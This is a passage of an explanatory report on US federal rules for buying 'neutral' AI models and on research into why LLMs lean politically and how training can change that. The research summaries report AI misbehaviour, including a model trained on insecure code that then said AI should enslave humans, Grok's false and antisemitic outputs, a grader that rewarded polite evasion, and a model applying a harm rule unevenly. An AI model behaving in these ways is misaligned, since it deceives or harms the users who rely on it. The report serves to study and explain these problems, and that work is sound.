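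The clause has one large exception for management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories. The department explained that applying the policy to research was complicated, and it promised more guidance.

### The objections, and GSA's retreat

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 3 August. Crowell & Moring compared the two versions in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA again removed the DEI example but kept both principles. A vendor would now owe decommissioning costs only if it failed to fix a problem after written notice, and GSA would cap the amount. The government would also have to explain the basis for its finding in enough detail for the vendor to fix the problem. Vendors would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

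Most of these changes dealt with fair procedure and left the meaning of neutrality as vague as before. Contractors and civil liberties groups still objected to the principles themselves, but for different reasons.

Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that GSA received more than 75 comments. Palantir, whose software gives agencies access to other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. It argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule and that the clause conflicted with normal commercial practice. Palantir also called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how another company's AI behaves.

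The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which speaks for contractors, similarly wrote that companies that merely operate or supply someone else's model cannot in general "guarantee model neutrality". This is a fair objection to making resellers liable for a model's politics, because a reseller can add a system prompt instructing the model to be balanced but can't inspect or redo the developer's training. OMB had allowed for this by telling agencies to consider how close a vendor is to the developer. The objection is weaker for a company such as OpenAI or xAI, which trains the model it sells.

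The civil liberties groups worried more about what officials might do with the clause. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology and Upturn asked GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles. They acknowledged that GSA had improved the draft, notably by removing a requirement that models produce outputs for all lawful purposes.

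Around 1 October 2026, GSA issued a final clause as a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its normal regulations before it completes formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final clause dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.

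The remaining text keeps a version of the truth-seeking principle but requires only an effort to meet it. It drops the word "truthful" and shortens "historical accuracy" to "accuracy". The second change removes a faint allusion to AI-generated images of racially diverse Founding Fathers.

GSA kept its tests, so the government may still assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing. It may also now suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas under the June draft a suspension would have lasted until the vendor had satisfactorily dealt with the problem. GSA capped decommissioning costs at 25% of the value of the affected order, so a vendor would owe at most $500,000 on a $2 million order.

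The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that it applies when the government buys a product that handles government data and has an LLM as a material feature. The clause does not cover a contractor's internal use of a chatbot.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thought the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually", but noted that GSA's options were limited while the executive order stood. The order still requires agencies to put both principles into their contracts, which GSA's clause alone no longer seems to do. Vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles"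 on request, even though GSA has deleted its list of them.

Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could label some content ideological and then refuse to work with the company behind it. The phrase is hard to apply. For example, if an employee asks for an essay in favour of a tax cut and the model adds a paragraph on the opposing case, Anthropic's test would count the paragraph as acknowledging another perspective, while a government tester might count it as political content nobody requested.

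Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also thought an agency could still use the clause to pressure a vendor. But he expected the shorter version to do much less harm, because it offers less opportunity for "political weaponization". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements but thought several remaining terms could keep companies out of the federal market.

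Responding to praise and criticism, a GSA spokesperson said the agency had been "highly collaborative" and was using the feedback to clarify contractors' obligations and reduce duplicated work. GSA has not publicly explained why it removed the neutrality requirement and said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes.

### The Pentagon keeps both principles

In a memo dated 20 October 2026, the day after GSA's clause became mandatory, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told the armed services and defence agencies that compliance with the White House's directives was required. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that came with the memo. An office buying an LLM uses one to choose how much information to demand, another to tell bidders which documents to submit, and a third to write the requirements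 into the contract.

Tenaglia allowed each part of the department to adapt the language to the context and risk of a purchase. This follows OMB's approach of asking for more documents where more is at stake. It also means two defence offices could buy the same model on different terms.

A company that sells one model to several agencies may therefore face several definitions of neutrality at once.

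| Version | Names DEI? | Rule on partisan judgments | How agencies check | If the vendor does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House order, July 2025 | Yes | No intentional ones, unless the user asks for them or can readily find them | Vendor's disclosures | Vendor pays decommissioning costs after a chance to fix the problem |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | No | Same as the order | Basic documents, with more on request | Agency can terminate if the vendor refuses to correct it |
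| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | No intentional ones, with no exception | Documents and undisclosed government tests | Suspension; uncapped decommissioning costs |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No | No systematic favouring of any side by default | Vendor's tests and documents | Time to fix it, then withheld payment or termination |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | No | Both principles kept | Documents, but no trade secrets | Written notice, then capped decommissioning costs |
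| GSA clause, October 2026 | No | None | Documents and government tests | Suspension at any time; costs capped at 25% of the order |

### A published partisan prompt

An invented example shows how these versions differ in practice. A company sells an agency a chatbot whose system prompt tells it to argue for the conservative position on disputed political questions, but never to misstate a fact. The company publishes the prompt and links to it from the chat window, so every user can read it.

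This chatbot probably complies with the White House's order because the partisan judgment that the company intentionally encoded is readily accessible to the end user. The White House also told OMB to accept disclosure as a way of complying, which would make little sense if a disclosed judgment were always a violation. An official who wanted to reject the chatbot could still cite the sentence requiring LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which has no exception of its own.

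OMB's memo keeps the exception, so the answer is the same under it. The agency can still buy a different chatbot, and a sensible agency probably would.

The chatbot fails under GSA's March draft because the company deliberately built in a partisan judgment, and publishing the prompt doesn't help. The company also couldn't easily argue that it had made "commercial efforts" to be neutral. The chatbot would probably fail under the June draft too, since GSA kept both principles and Crowell & Moring mention no exception for disclosed judgments. But the company would get written notice and could save its contract by deleting the instruction.

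It also fails under the Energy Department's clause because it favours one side by default. The company could fix this by making the chatbot neutral unless a user asks for the conservative case.

The company may well comply with GSA's October clause, because it has made reasonable efforts to keep the facts right and GSA no longer bans partisan judgments. But a government test could flag the chatbot's arguments as unsolicited ideological content, and the government could suspend the chatbot without first showing that the company had broken any rule.

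Under a Pentagon contract, the published prompt would probably be acceptable if the office copied the White House's principles together with the exception, but it would not be if the office tailored the language and left the exception out.

If the company kept the same prompt secret, it would clearly violate the order and OMB's memo. GSA's October clause does not expressly ban this, although the company would have to disclose known problems if the government asked for the relevant documents. GSA therefore dropped the rule against *hidden* partisan instructions, which was the easiest part of the order to defend, along with the parts that were hardest to apply.

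### No known case of enforcement

As of late 2026, no agency is publicly known to have refused or ended a contract because a model was untruthful or ideologically biased under the order. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking and accurate are "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote that the administration had not imposed any such repercussions by March 2026.

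Her main example is Grok. Hickok's organisation was part of the coalition that complained about Grok's claims of "white genocide" and its answers casting doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The administration instead expanded its use of Grok, including on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform open to more than 3 million military and civilian staff. Hickok is a party to this dispute, but the complaint concerned Grok's public answers, at least some of which were plainly false.

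Shortly before GSA released its March draft, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, over a dispute unrelated to any political lean in Claude's answers. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the dispute reportedly began when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes" without restriction.

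The order may have had an effect even without enforcement. An agency can quietly choose another bidder, and a developer may change its model before anyone complains. Agencies also had few occasions to enforce the order. The largest deals predated OMB's guidance. The Energy Department issued its clause two months after OMB's deadline for new policies, and the Pentagon issued its templates seven months after the deadline.

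The financial penalty may also be tiny for the companies that matter most. If GSA's October clause applied to an order at Grok's price of 42 cents per agency, the 25% cap would limit xAI's liability for decommissioning costs to about ten cents. Losing access to the federal market would hurt xAI far more, but that would happen only if an agency stopped using Grok.

GSA's agreement with xAI is due to end around March 2027. OMB told agencies to add the principles to an existing contract, where practicable, before using any option to extend it. Extending the xAI agreement would therefore test whether the government applies the principles to Grok, the chatbot that has drawn the most complaints under them.

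## Why do models lean, and can training make them neutral?

A vendor whose model fails an agency's bias test has to change the model, and the right change depends on why the model leans. Meta blamed the text available on the internet. Other possible causes are the people who rate answers during post-training, developers' rules against harmful answers, and spillover from training for other goals, such as truthfulness.

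Internet text has its main effect in pretraining, while the other three causes act in post-training. Researchers can therefore partly separate its effect from theirs by comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the chatbot its developer made from it. If Meta is right to blame internet text, the base model should already lean left.

### Political content in the training text

Most developers keep their training data secret. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined three models whose developers published theirs: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The researchers drew large random samples from each dataset and used language models to label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a political lean, but every dataset had between 1.66 and 2.55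 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The labelling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

The researchers then tested the models on 239 statements from European voting guides, collecting 2,160 answers per statement to average out the effects of wording and chance. On eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the models' positions closely matched those in their training documents. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. OLMo's base model already reached 0.91.

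These figures support Meta less than they seem to. The political positions in the four pretraining datasets were almost the same (an average correlation of 0.96), so a model would probably match a dataset it had never seen nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues also stress that a correlation doesn't show that changing the data would change the model. The 2023 study by the University of Washington and its partners, in which Llama looked right-wing, offers more direct evidence. Small models given extra pretraining on partisan news and Reddit posts generally moved towards the political side of the text.

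The most lopsided text was in the example answers for OLMo's first stage of post-training, where left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1, a wider gap than in the raw internet text. In the next stage, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, the ratio was 4.46 to 1. Political documents were only about half as common there as in pretraining, but developers select or generate this material themselves, so they are responsible for its balance.

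### Before and after post-training

Early comparisons suggested that post-training contributes to the lean. In 2023 Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. OpenAI's models trained on human ratings gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans than base models did. In 2024 David Rozado gave political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and found that they consistently leaned left. Base models scored near the centre, but they answered so incoherently that Rozado considered the result inconclusive.

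Later work has the same problem, because incoherent answers can average out near the centre. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that base models scored close to zero and their tuned versions scored clearly to the left, but the base models' scores were very uncertain because their answers were poor.

Aldahoul and colleagues took more precautions. They tested the base and tuned versions of three model families on policy questions from two large surveys of American voters. They asked each question ten times, reversing the order of the answer options in half the runs. They dropped a fourth family because its base model always chose the first option. The other base models mostly gave the same answer in either order, so they were not just picking by position.

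On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 on the researchers' scale and strong Republicans about +4.2. All three tuned models scored around −2.75, close to the strong Democrats.

| Model family | Leftward shift after tuning, 2022 questions | Leftward shift after tuning, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

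Aldahoul and colleagues concluded that post-training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo's base model leaned the same way as the finished one, only less strongly. Both could be right if post-training sharpens a weak tendency. For example, a base model might support a higher minimum wage in six tries out of ten, while a chatbot trained to answer consistently might support it every time. Post-training did make the models' positions more consistent. But Aldahoul and colleagues scored each base model by its most common answer to each question, and those answers were a near-even mix of liberal and conservative. Sharpening would make those answers more frequent without changing the mix, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

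Post-training also makes models give neutral answers more often. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a test based on politicians' social media posts, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version of Google's Gemma to 22.1% in the tuned version, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. The paper suggests that developers may have intended this. Post-training can therefore make a model neutral more often but further left when it takes a side.

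### Raters, rules against harm, and other goals

Santurkar and colleagues found the pattern one would expect if the raters were mostly liberal and well educated. But the three model families that Aldahoul and colleagues tested come from Abu Dhabi, China and the United States, so similar raters are unlikely to have worked on all of them. A more likely explanation is that developers often train a model on answers or ratings from another company's chatbot, which would pass on that chatbot's lean.

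*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared an earlier OLMo model's positions on issues from 32 US Supreme Court cases with its post-training data, which included a set of example answers and UltraFeedback, a set of ratings by GPT-4. It found no significant correlation. This is weak evidence against a link, because UltraFeedback had relevant documents for only 10 of the cases and the example answers for only 15.

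A rule against harmful answers could also produce a lean if a model applied it more readily to one side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.5. Asked for a harsh criticism of Christianity, the model listed ten kinds of harm, from institutional abuse to political authoritarianism. Asked the same about Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements. A rule that protected "any religion" would have stopped both answers, so the model applied the rule unevenly. None of these studies trained the same model with and without harm rules, a comparison that would show how much of the lean such rules cause.

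Training models to be truthful may also make them lean left. Fulay and colleagues reported in 2024 that this training produced a left lean by itself. If so, some of the lean is a by-product of a goal that nearly everyone shares.

Meta's explanation, which blames internet text, is therefore partly right. Pretraining text contains more left-leaning than right-leaning material, and some base models already lean slightly left. Llama fits the explanation better than the other families. Its base version scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, so most of its lean on that survey existed before tuning. On the 2024 questions, and for Qwen and Falcon on both surveys, tuning made a larger difference. Meta did not mention tuning, although it has more control over that stage of training than any other.

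### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

A developer that wants a neutral model usually starts with a written specification. Its staff turn the passage on neutrality into example answers, instructions for a grader, or a system prompt. They train the model to produce answers that the grader scores highly, test it, and often add the system prompt at release.

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and that it aimed for a chatbot that was "objective by default, with the user in control". A year later, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's specification around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The update keeps objectivity as one of the stronger defaults, according to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). A user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular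 viewpoint, but the model should not guess which one the user would like. For example, someone who has spent an hour praising conservative politicians should still get a balanced answer about tax policy unless they ask for the conservative case.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in philosophy to the old one and contrasts its rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Anthropic's specification, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), compares Claude to a person who has good personal values and is also extremely good at their job.

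Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes the constitution's principle on politics as treating different viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". Claude should help people reach their own conclusions and not steer them towards one. OpenAI's default concerns each answer on its own, while Anthropic's principle concerns how answers to different users compare, so Anthropic tests with paired prompts.

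Models don't always meet the aims in their specifications. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its models did not yet fully comply with its updated specification, as 林 reports.

### System prompts make answers more balanced and less helpful

A system prompt is the easiest way to apply such a rule. In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, readers saw less slant when models were instructed to be neutral, but the survey didn't measure whether those instructions made the models worse at one-sided tasks that users request.

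Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built a test that does. They matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as socialism with capitalism and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They then asked each model to argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, in five wordings, which gave 1,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 graded the answers in two ways:

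- Balance of wording: whether the two answers in a pair use similar framing, tone and scrutiny. The grader looks for 38 techniques, such as demanding strong evidence from only one side.
- Helpfulness: whether each answer does what the user asked. The researchers call this "Helpfulness Consistency", but the score is an average over single answers, so a model that is fully helpful to one side and half as helpful to the other could still get 75%.

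A model that hedges everything does well on political balance but badly on helpfulness, and the reverse is true of a model that adopts whatever view the user requests.

With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its website, Claude Opus 4.7's balance score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, as many fully helpful answers became only partly helpful. The prompt made answers less slanted but also blander, and the average of the two scores barely changed. A user who asks for the best case against gun control and gets a survey of both sides has reason to be annoyed, although some users would prefer the survey.

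Prompts also give only limited control over a model's political lean. In *Only a Little to the Left*, added instructions could not move the tuned models to the other side of the political spectrum. xAI's prompts moved Grok much further, but not always in the direction xAI wanted.

### Training on opposed requests

Training can change both scores together. Phan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. The training had two parts.

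In one, the model answered requests such as "Tell me how good X is" and "Tell me how bad X is", where X was a policy, movement or person on the left or the right. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, rewarding substantive help and penalising refusals and heavy hedging.

In the other part, the model answered open requests to "tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini had already written one answer with a hidden left slant and one with a hidden right slant. Gemini then scored the new answer by where it fell between them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The reward was the product of two numbers:

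*r* = *b* × *h*

Here *b*, for balance, is 4 for an answer midway between the slanted ones, 2 for a mild slant and 1 for a strong slant. Helpfulness, *h*, is 3 for a substantive answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 0 for a broken answer. A balanced, substantive answer earns 12, a mildly slanted but substantive one earns 6, and a balanced but fence-sitting one earns only 4. Multiplying the two scores prevents the model from earning a high reward with bland answers. It also means the researchers preferred a mild slant to fence-sitting.

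| Model | Balance of wording | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |

The retrained model scored higher than every leading model in the comparison. Some of that advantage came from training on one of the test's five wordings, "Tell me how good X is". Anthropic's paired prompts are a fairer check because the researchers had not used them in training. On those prompts, even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%, and refusals fell from 4% to zero.

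Neither of the two main scores directly measures whether the answers are true. A model might score well by finding equally persuasive but equally unreliable evidence for both sides. The researchers' choice of counterparts also matters. They paired the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, and "empathy" with "logic". If one member of a pair has done more harm, equally severe criticism of both would be a mistake.

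The midpoint has a similar weakness because it lies between two answers that Gemini wrote. If Gemini's left-slanted answers are subtler than its right-slanted ones, a model trained to aim for the midpoint will reproduce that imbalance. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having people write the slanted answers.

### Rewarding even-handed traits

Anthropic uses a broader method called character training, which rewards Claude for answers that reflect a set of values and traits. It has trained for even-handedness since early 2024, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Phan and colleagues used the same public prompts, Opus 4.7 scored 90% and refused 3% of requests. The two tests may have used different graders or system prompts.

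These scores don't show how much the character training contributed, because Anthropic did not publish results for the same model without it. But Claude Mythos 5.1 later reached 98.3% without a system prompt, so training alone can make a model highly even-handed by this measure.

The choice of grader matters more in training than in testing. When Anthropic checked its evaluation, GPT-5, acting as a grader, sometimes passed polite evasions. Such errors would only inflate a test score, but in training they would reward evasion and make the model evade more often.

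A different approach teaches a model to recognise slant. For *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), researchers wrote 3,240 new pairs of political prompts and generated answers from four editorial positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained a model on these answers, each labelled with its position, and tested it with the label "UNBIASED". They compared it with a model trained without labels and one trained with shuffled labels. Any benefit that remained after shuffling could not have come from the meaning of the labels.

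### Changing a model's internal activity

Developers can also change a model's internal activity while it writes. They first record that activity as the model processes left-leaning and right-leaning text, calculate the direction in which the two sets of recordings differ, and then shift the activity along that direction. In 2025 Kim and colleagues used this method to make small open models write more liberal or more conservative text.

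Their result shows that a developer can adjust a model's lean without retraining, but it doesn't show where neutral is. The developer still has to decide how much to adjust the lean, using a test that has its own definition of neutral. Too strong an adjustment also makes the model's text less coherent. A study of neutrality would have to report accuracy, helpfulness and slant at each strength, as Phan and colleagues did for helpfulness and slant with the system prompt.

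### Rewording, long conversations and other languages

In the one case researchers checked, the gains from paired training held with differently worded prompts. Qwen improved on Anthropic's prompts as well as its own, and the average of its balance and helpfulness scores was still the highest when other leading models replaced GPT-5.5 as the grader.

A model's stance can still depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, tuned models' stances agreed across different prompts only about 50% to 62% of the time. Agreement for Llama and Qwen rose to between 70% and 74% after the researchers excluded neutral and unsure answers, so much of the instability was between taking a side and not taking one, which is the distinction a neutrality rule depends on. Aldahoul and colleagues found more stability when they reworded only the instruction and kept the survey questions the same.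 An agency that tests each question in a single wording could easily pass a model that would fail under another.

Long conversations are largely untested. Phan and colleagues trained and tested on single replies, and they point out that a lean may appear only later. For example, a model might become slightly less helpful over twenty messages after a user mentions supporting a party while asking for help with a job application, and a test of paired single prompts would miss this.

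Earlier research summarised by Ceron and colleagues found that steering a model's politics in one language also changes its positions in others. This suggests neutrality training in English could make a model more neutral in Spanish, but could also apply an American idea of the political centre to countries with different parties and disputes. Phan and colleagues chose topics from US and Western politics and expect other places to need their own.

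### Side effects of narrow training

Retraining a model on politics could also change behaviour that has nothing to do with politics. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without warning the user. About 20% of the model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were then disturbing, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant it was, more from the deception than from the code itself.

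Researchers at OpenAI later traced much of this effect to a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters, and found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse it. Narrow training therefore does not always cause broad changes, and those changes need not be permanent. They depend on what the training implies about the model's character.

Betley and colleagues did not study political retraining, so their result only suggests that it carries a risk. Training examples that reward contempt for one group might imply a malicious character, while balanced answers about taxes don't. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 on a change in instructions and code, not retraining, so they are not a case of this effect.

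Phan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the effects of political training spread to tasks it didn't cover, although they welcomed the spread. They asked Qwen to choose between outcomes for different numbers of people from different groups and calculated how it traded one group's lives against another's, which it had not been trained to do. Before the political training, Qwen valued the lives of every non-white group well below those of white people. The typical ratio was about 38 to 1, calculated from the paper's logarithmic scores, and it fell to about 3 to 1 after training. The ratio between people of different political orientations fell from about 28 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

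The model's policy preferences also moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden scored −9.4 and the Republican Mitt Romney +9.5, although the researchers had trained it only to treat requests alike. If about 1,000 prompts can change how a model values human lives, a developer needs to test much more than politics after such training. For example, training a model not to refuse political questions might also make it less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

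## Can a model be both truth-seeking and neutral?

The White House's order requires a model to be both truthful and neutral. The two requirements can conflict when the evidence supports a factual belief that one party's voters hold more often than the other's. A truthful answer then helps that party, and a model that tried to help neither would have to state the facts less clearly.

The severity of the conflict between truth-seeking and neutrality depends on how neutrality is defined. The order's neutrality principle bars developers from manipulating answers or encoding partisan judgments, and reporting evidence accurately does neither. But the Energy Department's clause, which bans systematically disfavouring any "viewpoint", creates a conflict when a viewpoint is false. So does a test like Schaul's, which counts an answer as neutral only if it includes both sides' arguments.

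### Three kinds of question

Some political disputes are about settled facts. If a user asks what has caused recent global warming, the truthful answer is human activity, mainly the burning of fossil fuels. Democrats accept this more often than Republicans. The truth-seeking principle requires the model to give that answer plainly and to admit uncertainty where it exists, such as how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause. Neutrality still requires the model not to mock a user who doubts the answer or add an unrequested argument for a carbon tax, but it can't require equal space for the view that the warming is natural.

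The moral status of abortion is a question of value. Biology can describe how a fetus develops, but no experiment can show when it acquires a right to life, or how to weigh that right against a woman's claim over her own body. Here truth-seeking requires only that the model describe each position accurately and present neither as a scientific finding. Neutrality requires more. Stray and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill's advice to engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", which here means giving the best case for each side. Some readers will object anyway. One participant in their survey objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers, writing that there were not "two sides of this coin".

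The dispute over voter ID laws is partly empirical, since research can test whether they reduce turnout. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2014 that new ID rules had lowered turnout by roughly two to three percentage points in Kansas and Tennessee. The economists Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons later studied the whole country from 2008 to 2018 and found no significant effect on turnout, overall or for any racial group, and no effect on voter fraud. A truthful answer would therefore disappoint both Democrats who think the laws keep large numbers of people from voting and Republicans who think they stop a lot of fraud.

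Whether the laws are fair is a separate question. Someone could accept that turnout doesn't fall and still think it unfair to burden people who lack ID for so little benefit. Someone else could accept that turnout falls slightly and still think it reasonable to ask any voter to show ID. The model should report the research on turnout as evidence, then set out both views of fairness without choosing between them. If a user asks only "Are voter ID laws racist?", a one-word answer would hide the difference between what the laws do and whether they are fair.

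### False balance

Journalists faced the problem of neutrality about facts long before AI developers did. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of bias in news writing, defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. False balance often starts from a good rule, to present both sides and let readers decide. The rule suits opinions but misleads readers when applied to facts that anyone can check. In one of the paper's examples, a writer treats a documented fact as an open question by saying it's "OK to conclude" that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, since nobody has proved that he was born elsewhere.

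Adding a correction doesn't fully solve the problem. The paper cites research by Barrera and colleagues in which false claims could still sway an audience after a fact-check. It also cites Panievsky's finding that journalists who want to prove their neutrality may include the other side's talking points even when these have no factual basis. AI companies accused of a left lean have the same incentive. GLAAD's complaint that Llama 4 referred to discredited conversion therapy was about this kind of false balance.

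*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) recommends presenting several reasonable viewpoints as one practical way to approximate neutrality, but lists "both-sidesism" among the drawbacks. The method depends on what counts as "reasonable", which the paper acknowledges is contentious.

Models don't necessarily fall into false balance under pressure from users. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models would soften their account of established science for users who voiced scepticism, and none did. With these users, Llama's use of language asserting a scientific consensus roughly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185 on the paper's measure. That protects accuracy, but sceptics get a more insistent answer than other people do, whereas an even-handed model would give everyone the same facts in much the same tone.

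Proportional coverage is a better rule than equal space. Vlahos and colleagues, who compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia, told their AI judges that a neutral article presents significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally", doesn't exaggerate fringe views and doesn't state seriously contested claims as facts. By this definition, an article on climate change can be neutral while giving little space to the view that the warming is natural. But the definition leaves unclear whose disagreement counts, and voters seriously contest the human cause of warming while climate scientists hardly do.

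### What happened when researchers trained models only on truth

False balance sacrifices truth to neutrality, but neutrality can also suffer if training a model to be truthful gives it a political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. Developers usually train models to be helpful, harmless and truthful at the same time, so a lean in the finished model could come from any of these three goals.

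The researchers used reward models, which give each statement a score. They started from Pythia base models in three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each size separately on four datasets to score true answers above false ones. The datasets covered facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit falsehoods, and 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote. MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias* gives typical examples: the British Museum is in London (true), and the Danube is the longest river in Africa (false).

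The twelve resulting models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. For instance, one left-leaning statement was that the law should mandate paid family leave, while a right-leaning one was that employers should decide. Eleven of the twelve models gave left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

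The effect varied a lot by topic. Each figure below is the general gap of −0.050 plus the paper's adjustment for that topic. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Right-leaning score minus left-leaning score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 |
| Immigration | −0.101 |
| Climate change | −0.066 |
| Healthcare | +0.017 |
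| Taxation | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 |

The scores have no natural unit, so these numbers are useful mainly for comparison. Fulay and colleagues name climate among the topics with an especially strong left lean. They found this in the ordinary reward models they also tested, which other developers had trained on human preferences. In the models trained on truth, the gap on climate did not differ significantly from the general gap. This is surprising, because climate is the topic on which truthfulness would most obviously favour the left.

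### Rival explanations

The left lean appeared even though the researchers had removed political content from the datasets before training, which suggests that it did not arise simply because some of the "facts" were political. They found this content by searching for political keywords and checking the results by hand. It made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others.

The models might also have learned differences in style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model could give both lower scores for that reason alone. To check this, the researchers trained a simple program that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may well explain the result for that dataset, but its results on the other three datasets didn't clearly match those of the larger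 models.

The lean may also have been in Pythia already. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model rated variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one preferred "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers traced such differences back to the pretrained models. They didn't test for a party lean, but their result challenges Fulay and colleagues, who used only Pythia for the truth-trained models. Training the same models on a goal unrelated to truth would have helped show whether truthfulness mattered at all, but Fulay and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

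Two studies from 2025 also found that larger models lean further left. *Large Means Left*, by Exler, Schutera and colleagues, found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties on a German voting questionnaire. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found that larger models were further to the libertarian left across 14 languages. Neither study trained models for truthfulness, so neither replicates the main result, and no direct replication seems to have appeared.

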